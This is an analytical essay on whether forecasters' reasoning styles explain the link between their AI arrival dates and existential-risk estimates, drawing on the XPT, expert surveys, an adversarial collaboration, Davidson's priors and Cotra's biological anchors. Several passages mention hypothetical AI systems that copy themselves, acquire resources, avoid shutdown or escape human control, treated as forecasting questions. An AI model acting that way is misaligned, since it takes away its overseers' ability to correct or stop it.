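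Researchers can correct for random error if they know how large it is, which they can estimate by giving people the same questionnaire twice and seeing how closely the scores agree. With a reliability of 0.6, dividing the observed correlation of 0.54 by the square root of 0.6 recovers the original 0.7. This correction doesn't help if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing. A questionnaire about trust in base rates might miss a general expectation that the world changes slowly. If that expectation also influenced both estimates, a correlation between them would remain however reliable the questionnaire was.

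Because the formula uses only the three correlations, it also gives the same answer whether style shaped people's opinions of AI or their opinions shaped their style.

### Groups and individuals

The XPT figures mostly compare one group's median with another's, which doesn't show whether the people who give early dates also give high risks. Such a comparison therefore can't test whether the two estimates are still correlated among people with the same reasoning style. With only two groups, it also can't separate the effect of any difference in style from the effects of other differences. The experts had less experience of forecasting tournaments than the superforecasters and were more likely to work on existential risk. According to the tournament's main report, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on such work in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

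Pooling the groups and calculating a correlation across all participants wouldn't solve this. If two camps of equal size had averages two standard deviations apart on both dates and risk estimates, the pooled correlation would be 0.5 even if dates and risk estimates were unrelated within each camp. That is almost the same as the 0.49 in the worked example, where style was the cause. Researchers therefore need to report the correlation within each camp as well.

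The best-known difference between the XPT groups is that 42% of experts reported attending effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 42% covers all 80 experts, only 32 of whom specialised in AI, so the rate among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

The attendance rates are 33 percentage points apart. If attendance were the only thing that mattered, and the rate among AI experts were also 42%, people who had attended a meetup would have to differ from those who hadn't by about three times the gap between the groups. Attendees would have to put the risk of extinction by 2100 about 8 percentage points higher, which is easy to believe, and the date of advanced AI about 42 years earlier, which is much harder to believe. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the reported gaps are between medians, which don't combine as neatly as averages. They suggest that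 meetup attendance would explain the gap in risk better than the gap in dates. The figures also don't show whether worried people went to meetups or people became worried by going.

Changes in averages over time raise a similar problem. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. The median answers to two questions about extinction or severe disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10%, and on a separate question the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If earlier dates directly raised risk estimates, we would expect the estimates to have gone up.

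But the two surveys did not follow the same people, and something else could have made researchers less worried in the meantime. Averages can also move together without a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries with no apparent connection.

Even a correlation across individuals would not show that the way a person reasons affects their estimates. Perhaps people who favour first-principles reasoning give early dates because they also tend to work in AI, and would give the same dates if they reasoned differently. To find out, researchers would have to change how people reason, either by asking each person to forecast both ways or by randomly assigning people to one.

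### Correlations among individuals

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, found a correlation of −0.25 between respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential security and agreed to have their answers made public. One respondent took AGI to mean a system that could automate the vast majority of jobs.

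This correlation is weak, with differences in dates accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If all 59 people answered both questions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The link might be stronger in a more varied group. A commenter on the survey pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms from AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. Leaving out people at one end of a range usually weakens a correlation. The XPT's participants varied much more. Another commenter calculated that the middle 90% of their estimates of AI extinction risk ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. A few very high estimates could dominate an ordinary correlation across such a wide range, so researchers would do better to compare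 people's rankings.

Fewer than 60 people in the XPT gave a date for advanced AI, so its data could support only a rough estimate of the correlation between the dates and the risks people gave. With a sample of that size, the correlation is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction.

Grace and colleagues have far more data. They surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,714 estimated when machines would outperform people at every task and 2,637 answered one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, so at least 1,573 answered both kinds of question. The main results report the timeline and risk estimates separately, but the individual answers could show how strongly the two are related.

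Any calculation of that correlation would need to account for how the questions were worded. Half the researchers gave the year in which they thought a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability for a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. The combined forecast for automating every occupation was also about 70 years later than the one for automating every task, although the two milestones sound nearly the same. Combining answers to different wordings would add noise to the dates and probably hide part of any link.

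*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. Agreement that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" was strongly related to other beliefs, but this is poor evidence about timelines. Someone could reject the statement because she expects AGI soon, or because she thinks even a distant danger deserves attention. The survey's other question about timing was when people *should* build AGI. Those who saw AI as a tool tended to want it sooner, but the question didn't measure when they expected it.

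Field also found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstated the catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Learning about the idea may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. Selection may also have contributed, because only about 10% of those Field emailed took part and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

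None of this tests reasoning style. Field discusses a contrast between an engineering approach, which starts from existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers the limits of very advanced systems, but he didn't measure which approach his respondents took. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data come from a later project with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. They record each person's camp, their estimated probability of extinction, and how that probability would change if certain events occurred. One participant, under the alias Eve, gave a 3% chance of extinction and would have kept it at 3% after a severe wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. This is useful evidence about what would change an individual's mind, but the data don't measure how people reason in general.

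No published survey of AI forecasts seems to have measured reasoning style separately from opinions about AI. Researchers could easily do this by giving people the details of a building project or a new medicine, along with the record of similar cases, and measuring how far their estimates moved towards the record. The same people would then estimate AI timelines and risk. With about 400 participants, the correlation between reliance on the record and the AI estimates would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, which is precise enough to distinguish a strong link from a weak one.

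### Results that would count for and against

These results would support the common-cause explanation:

- People's style on subjects unrelated to AI predicts both their dates and their risk estimates.
- Among people of equal style, the link between dates and risks nearly disappears once researchers correct for measurement error.
- Style measured before people have thought much about AI predicts the estimates they give later.
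- People assigned at random to reason from mechanisms give earlier dates and higher risks than people assigned to reason from past cases.

These would count against it:

- Style predicts dates but not risks, or risks but not dates.
- The link stays about as strong among people of equal style, even with a reliable measure.
- People change their style after changing their minds about AI, but not the other way round.
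- The link disappears when everyone estimates the risk for AI arriving in the same year, which would mean that early dates were raising the risk estimates.
- Shared object-level beliefs remove the link, and style doesn't predict who holds those beliefs.
- The link appears when researchers pool different communities but not within any of them.

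## Do the worried and the sceptical reason differently?

The most direct evidence comes from a project that followed the XPT. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) concluded that the concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

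### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics had all taken part in the XPT, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them, and the organisers expected everyone in the group to put the risk above 10%.

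The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is far stricter than the XPT's definition of "catastrophe", which required the death of a tenth of humanity.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
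| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Average estimate at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Average estimate at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |

Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so some of this small convergence came from the news rather than the sceptics' arguments.

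It is hard to argue that the sceptics in this study barely knew the case for AI risk, as critics of the XPT had suggested about its superforecasters. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's position. In a survey at the end, both camps could list most of their opponents' best arguments.

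The sceptics did leave out one argument when they listed the concerned group's best ones, which was that humanity will survive only if many separate things go right. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. At least one sceptic had heard the argument from a concerned participant on a call. But the argument is about which outcome to treat as the default, so a difference in reasoning style might well make it hard for sceptics to appreciate.

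The camps still disagreed when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### What each camp counted as evidence

Many of the sceptics distrusted long arguments in general. One, under the alias Blake, said on a call that theories usually fail in practice unless they are solidly grounded in something like mathematics. Another, Gus, had discussed many thought experiments at college and concluded that people should be very suspicious of them. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other camp was over how many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out.

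The concerned thought past cases were a poor guide to AI. Wesley told Blake that he was making arguments about AI itself because reference classes were less useful here than in most forecasting. Pascal thought base rates would not help much if AI could make the world economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley also argued, as Yudkowsky had years earlier, that different reference classes support different starting estimates, and he concluded that nobody should start out extremely confident.

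Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill off a species that has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

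These comments support the premise that the two camps reason differently, but each camp also used the kind of argument it was supposed to distrust. The concerned reasoned from a reference class when they argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the many large mammals that disappeared as humans spread across the continents. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often animals had died out when humans arrived, as someone relying on a base rate should.

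The sceptics made many claims about mechanisms. They argued that an AI would need advanced robotics to kill everyone, that developers might run out of useful training data, and that deceiving people would use up a system's resources and make it perform worse. They also argued for a low risk of extinction by dividing it into many required steps and estimating each one. This is first-principles reasoning, which they distrusted when it led to high estimates.

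The two camps' reasoning differed most clearly in how much they trusted multi-step arguments and how slowly they expected the world to change. The concerned camp was also more willing to extrapolate trends. Xander, for instance, cited a tenfold improvement in AI efficiency every two years. Both camps used base rates and mainly disagreed about which ones applied, so they differed less clearly there.

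Rosenberg and colleagues describe all this as observations about participants' reasoning, and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They inferred styles from what participants wrote and said, but did not score each person's style or count how often each camp used each kind of argument, so a reader can't tell how typical Blake and Wesley were. Anyone sorting the comments would also have known which camp each speaker belonged to.

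Recruitment is a further problem because the organisers chose people for their opposed opinions, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate differences among people in general. Nine of the 11 sceptics were also superforecasters, who had built their records on questions where the past is often a good guide. Their reasoning habits may reflect experience in tournaments more than scepticism about AI. Comparing them with worried superforecasters would separate the two influences, but the project included no worried superforecasters.

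### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For every event, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers worked out each person's implied probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

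They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a person expects an answer to change her estimate. Call the event C and an existential catastrophe U. The calculation is:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(q, p) is a measure of how far an estimate has moved when it goes from p to q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

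The logarithms are to base 10. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more on a log scale than it would in percentage points, which suits a question where many people's estimates are tiny.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her risk estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information from learning whether it happens is about 0.0045. That is about 2.1% of the maximum, 0.217, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

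To compare people who start from different risk estimates, Rosenberg and colleagues reported each question's value as a percentage of the most a person could learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly certain, so even a perfect answer has an expected value of only 0.0034 for her. For someone at 25%, the maximum is 0.24.

Apart from the question about economic growth by 2070, the most valuable question for each camp was whether people it trusted would change their minds. One question asked whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The other asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe.

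| | Superforecasters reach 5% | Alignment researchers halve their estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Value to sceptics, as a share of the maximum | 1.15% | 0% |
| Value to the concerned, as a share of the maximum | 0.43% | 2.43% |
| Sceptics' median estimate if it happens | 1% | 0.10% |
| Concerned median estimate if it happens | 28% | 6% |

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to have taken a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of convincing new evidence than to have meant to follow their peers blindly. If the camps disagreed only about facts concerning AI, evidence that convinced one should presumably convince the other, so the researchers treat these answers as a sign of deeper disagreement.

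The two questions aren't symmetrical, though, because one is about superforecasters becoming more worried and the other is about alignment researchers becoming less worried. A researcher whose estimate fell from 20% to 10% would still be a hundred times more worried than the median sceptic, who could reasonably learn nothing from the change. It would have been fairer to ask the sceptics what they would think if alignment researchers they respected became more worried. Distrust did play some part, since Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

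The answers about theoretical and practical evidence have a similar weakness. Both camps gave a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a solution to the alignment problem that worked in principle. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.10%. If METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.10% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at 25%. The concerned camp appears to respond to theory and the sceptics to demonstrations.

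But the theoretical result was good news, while the demonstration was bad news. Someone who thinks AI is almost certainly safe has little reason to be relieved by a new safety theory, even if she trusts theories. Experts chosen by the concerned camp would also have decided whether the solution counted. The sceptics didn't respond to every demonstration, either. The median participant in each camp would have learned nothing from four peer-reviewed examples of AI models developing convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Gus had already reviewed a paper making that claim and expected more to follow.

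The concerned disagreed about what the METR finding would mean, so if they shared a style of reasoning, it did not lead them to the same interpretation. Some would take the finding as a sign that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others would be reassured that someone had caught the problem in time.

The METR question was still the best one for reducing the disagreement. The organisers illustrate this with Blake, who put the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR or a similar group made such a finding, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, so they would be further apart. If nobody did, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance of the finding. On average, the gap would shrink by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%, because Yael would become less worried without the finding.

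So the camps' forecasts for the years up to 2030 explain little of their disagreement. Different ways of reasoning would produce this result, but so would different beliefs about later AI systems. Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. A person's present estimate of the risk has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, so if she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising it above 1%.

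These estimates can change a lot with the time spent on them. When the concerned spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, their median was 17%. The event made them more worried in the short exercise but less worried in the longer one, perhaps because the longer one led them to think about how society would react. The large differences between the camps are therefore more credible than the exact rankings of the questions.

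### Expectations for the long run

The camps agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked everyone about a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years. In the table, powerful AI means a system that outperforms humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. A bad outcome means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population, or lowers people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

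| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Bad outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |

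The figures for the three periods don't add up to the figure for the whole thousand years because each is a separate median. Participants stressed that they had little confidence in such distant forecasts, so the near agreement on 30% and 40% may partly reflect how hard it is to be precise about them.

Even so, these are surprising answers for people who supposedly rely on precedent. No machine has ever outperformed people in nearly all kinds of mental work, yet the median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that one would by 2100. The same sceptic gave a 30% chance of a kind of bad outcome that AI has never caused. Someone who considered only that past predictions of human-level AI had failed and that past technologies had not destroyed humanity would have given much lower figures for both.

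The sceptics mostly expected each stage to take longer. They thought that a long tail of difficult tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would master physical work later than mental work. They also thought it more likely than the concerned did that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that people would not use it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. Their median probability for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% among the concerned. Three of the 11 sceptics thought that AI would never displace humans as the main force in the world.

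This fits the general expectation of slow change better than it fits a distrust of theory. The sceptics would accept a long argument about AI if its conclusion lay several centuries away. But they supported their expectation of slow change with specific claims about robots, regulation and how fast businesses adopt new tools. The project therefore gives the least support to the version of the premise in which the camps differ only in method.

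The question about economic growth divided the two camps most sharply. The sceptics' answers ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, and those of the concerned from 15% to 75%. But this division disappeared when the organisers asked how such growth would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Among the concerned, five answered more likely and six less likely. Some people in each camp thought rapid growth would show that humans had kept powerful AI under control, while others thought it would show that dangerous systems were close.

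### Whether the difference is specific to AI

Reasoning style can only be a common cause if it is a general habit that people bring to AI. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the project had not shown this. The concerned might trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, or only when those arguments conclude that AI is dangerous. In the second case, the reader wrote, they might be using special pleading to defend an idea they were attached to.

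Another reader suggested a more charitable explanation. Sceptics can point out that nobody has ever built a human-level AI, or a cheap and easily copied technology that has killed more than a million people. Those who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, and an explanation of something new is bound to be theoretical. On this view, the worried use multi-step arguments because of the position they are defending, and would use base rates if they were defending a different one. Their way of reasoning would then be a result of their worry, not a cause of it.

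A third reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't reflect well on the worried, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of why people make them. That objection is relevant to who is right about AI, but it doesn't help establish whether the habit is general.

The project's record partly supports the second reader, since the concerned participants did use a base rate, the extinction of large mammals, when one favoured them. To settle the matter, someone would have to observe the same people arguing about another subject. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to know whether the difference persists in other debates, but they did not give their 22 participants another subject to discuss.

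The XPT also covered dangers other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 9%, and the median expert put it at 20%. For extinction from any source, the medians were 1% and 6%. These estimates include AI, so they don't by themselves show that the experts were also more worried about everything else.

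The separate figures for nuclear war are more useful. Superforecasters put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, and nuclear experts put it at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times as high. For AI, the AI experts' figure was 7.9 times the superforecasters'. The proportional gap was therefore almost the same for a weapon that has existed for decades as for AI systems that did not yet exist. The institute noted that the groups' views were most similar on nuclear risk, which is true in percentage points.

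This counts against the idea that the experts abandoned their normal standards when they considered AI. It also fits with the near agreement on asteroids and other natural causes of extinction, for which there is a long record. Neither nuclear war nor AI has ever caused human extinction, so forecasters have to go beyond the record on both, and the experts gave higher estimates when they did.

But the nuclear experts and the AI experts were different people. Each group may have been more worried about its own field, either because studying a danger makes it seem greater or because people choose to study dangers that already worry them. The comparison between groups can't rule this out. The correlation between individuals' estimates for AI and for other risks is better evidence, but the explanations Karger suggests for it, such as a general belief that the world is fragile, don't involve a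 difference in reasoning.

Different habits with numbers could also explain why some people give higher risk estimates on every subject. Some people may write 1% for any disaster they consider possible but unlikely, while others distinguish between 1% and 0.01%. The first group would give higher estimates even if both groups reasoned about the evidence in the same way. Superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, so this might account for part of the gap between them and the experts.

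Reliance on precedent alone doesn't easily explain the superforecasters' own answers. According to Hadshar, they gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. People who start with the record would be expected to put nuclear weapons first, because the United States used them in war in 1945 and there have been close calls since. But for extinction, the superforecasters put AI first at 0.38%, about five times as likely as nuclear war at 0.074%, with engineered pathogens at 0.01%. They can't have taken that ranking from the frequency of past events, so they must have given some weight to arguments about what AI might be able to do.

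The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This also suggests that some individual trait affected forecasts across subjects, but that trait could be care, temperament or familiarity with forecasting as easily as a preference for one kind of evidence. In the 2023 project, the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers of their work guessed that the concerned might be more open to new experiences. Neither the XPT nor the later project reported measuring personality. If openness made people both more receptive to long arguments and more willing to take strange dangers seriously, it could be the common cause, and reasoning style could be one of its effects.

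Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is some evidence against a general difference in reasoning style, at least in its simplest form, because people who trusted bold arguments on every question should have stood out on the short-range questions too. They might not have, though, if everyone relied on the same recent trends, which were available for the cost of training AI models but not for human extinction. A general difference in style could therefore exist and still affect only forecasts of events with little or no record.

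## Does reasoning style move the expected arrival date?

The second premise of the common-cause explanation is that the same person, with the same knowledge of AI, would give a different date if they reasoned differently. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking people to forecast both ways, but two sets of forecasts offer partial evidence. Around 2020, two researchers at Open Philanthropy forecast the arrival of very capable AI, one from the record of past technologies and the other from a model of how computing power produces intelligence. In 2022, the XPT recorded superforecasters' expectations about computing power and their dates for AI, so we can compare those dates with the dates a model would produce from their own beliefs.

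### A date from failure alone

Someone who knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success can still estimate when it will arrive, using Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

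By 2026 there had been 70 failures, so the chance of another in the following year was 71/72. The chance of 24 more in a row is:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 94/95 = 71/95

The chance of continued failure through 2050 is about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of AGI by then. The chance of failure falls to 50% in 2097, the median arrival date. Each further year without success makes the median two years later.

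Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, started from Laplace's rule but found serious faults in it. Someone applying the rule in 1956, when the field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, would have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule also gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether a trial lasts a day or thirty years.

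Davidson replaced the 50% with a figure based on ambitious inventions that scientists were deliberately trying to build, inventions that had changed the nature of work, and how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous conjectures. He judged the chance of success in the first year of AI research to be between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the chance of success in the year after n failed years is 1/(n + X). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2.

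The choice of X makes a large difference to the forecast for 2050:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2050, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 25% |
| 1/100 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 2% |

All four forecasts use the same style of reasoning and the same 70 years of failure, but the highest is about twelve times the lowest.

Davidson then changed what counts as a trial, because AI might depend less on elapsed time than on how many people work on it or how much computing power they have. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Doubling a quantity takes about 70 increases of 1%, so a year in which computing power doubles contains about 70 trials, while a year in which it stays level contains none.

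His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two are higher because he expected both quantities to keep growing quickly. He had extrapolated a trend inside a reference-class forecast, which illustrates how hard it is to separate the two methods. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

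A reader of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work, thought Laplace's rule was less unreasonable than Davidson suggested, because the people at Dartmouth had been very optimistic. The reader also suspected him of counting the failures twice. AGI seems highly ambitious partly because nobody has built it, so starting with a low probability for that reason and then lowering it for 65 years of failure uses the same evidence both times. Davidson replied that AGI would have seemed ambitious in 1956 too, but he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make his estimates too low.

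He also gave an example in which the optimism of Laplace's rule leads to a very pessimistic forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows the rule. By 2020, so many failures would be very surprising if AGI were possible, so she would be more than 90% sure that it is impossible and would give less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. If she had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the failures would have surprised her much less, and she would give a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036.

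Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it is far away. Within his framework, a person who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### The record of hype

Many XPT superforecasters used a different reference class, past predictions about AI. Hadshar quotes teams that cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's failed forecasts and thought that AI experts had a record of extreme optimism. One superforecaster who expected faster progress than most recalled that many of the others saw recent advances as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Sceptics also reminded him that technologies such as the internet had done less for economic growth than enthusiasts predicted.

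A record of failed predictions is a reason to doubt the next one, but it doesn't show when AI will arrive instead. Suppose people have announced the imminent arrival of human-level AI ten times and been wrong each time. Laplace's rule would give the eleventh announcement a one in twelve chance of being right. If it is wrong, AI might arrive five or five hundred years after the predicted date, and the ten failures don't help to choose between these. A forecaster who gives a late date because of the failures must also be relying on something else, perhaps a general expectation that the world changes slowly.

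The record of past AI predictions can also support an early date. Some XPT teams noted that AI researchers had recently reached several milestones sooner than expected, and treated this as a reason to expect advanced AI earlier. Whether predictions about AI have been too optimistic or too cautious depends on which years and which predictions a forecaster includes.

One team's account of its own disagreement is the most direct evidence that reasoning style affected dates in the XPT. A few members expected advanced AI within a decade, while others expected it later. The team thought the main difference was "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The members had worked on the same question and read each other's arguments, so differences in knowledge probably mattered less than they do between experts and superforecasters.

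But both sides of that team reasoned from the past. Those with early dates extended the progress of the previous year or two, and those with late dates looked at about 75 years of disappointed hopes. They disagreed about how much history to use, so their dispute was between trend extrapolation and base rates and had little to do with trust in arguments about mechanisms.

### A date from computing power

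Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of AI from a model of how it works. Her biological anchors model of 2020 estimates when people will be able to afford the computing power to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's guide to the model, sets out the method, which works roughly as follows:

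1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train an artificial neural network that does as much.
3. Forecast how quickly the affordable amount will grow as computing becomes cheaper, companies spend more and better algorithms achieve the same results with less computation.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

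The second step is the most speculative. Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates, which she called anchors. One was the total computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Others depended on whether a system would have to learn from tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. The model gave a 46% chance that the computing power would be affordable by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050.

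Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes Cotra's forecast as an inside view and Davidson's as an outside view. It gives Davidson's probability of arrival by 2050 as about 11%, less than a quarter of Cotra's. The two worked at the same organisation, and Cotra had commented on Davidson's report, so it's unlikely that one of them knew much more about AI. This is fairly good evidence that a forecaster's method can greatly change the forecast.

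It is weaker evidence about what people believe. Davidson deliberately left out how good AI systems already were and how fast they were improving, and he warned readers not to treat the result as his overall opinion. He also forecast machines that could do virtually any mental task as cheaply as a person, which is a higher bar than Cotra's. Karnofsky supported Cotra's model, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it and valued it as a way to set limits on the date.

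People who reason from mechanisms also disagree with one another and change their own minds. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole approach was flawed and expected AI sooner, because researchers would be looking for better methods in the meantime. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, with no obvious change in her style of reasoning. She had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could then help automate everything else. She had also come to think that such a system could learn mostly from short tasks, which makes training much cheaper.

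A single input can have a larger effect. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, looks back at Cotra's model and at a later version by Davidson, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Both versions assumed that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6 times a year. Measured growth from 2020 to 2025 was 10.7 times a year, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected. At 3.6 times a year, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years, compared with about 12 years at 10.7 times. With the new measurements, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030.

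### Superforecasters' beliefs in Cotra's model

XPT participants had forecast the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI training run and the improvement of algorithms. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left the rest of it unchanged. These were the inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
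| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, and the two forecasts are only loosely comparable. The superforecasters predicted progress in image recognition, while Cotra estimated progress towards a far more general system and expected it to be slower.

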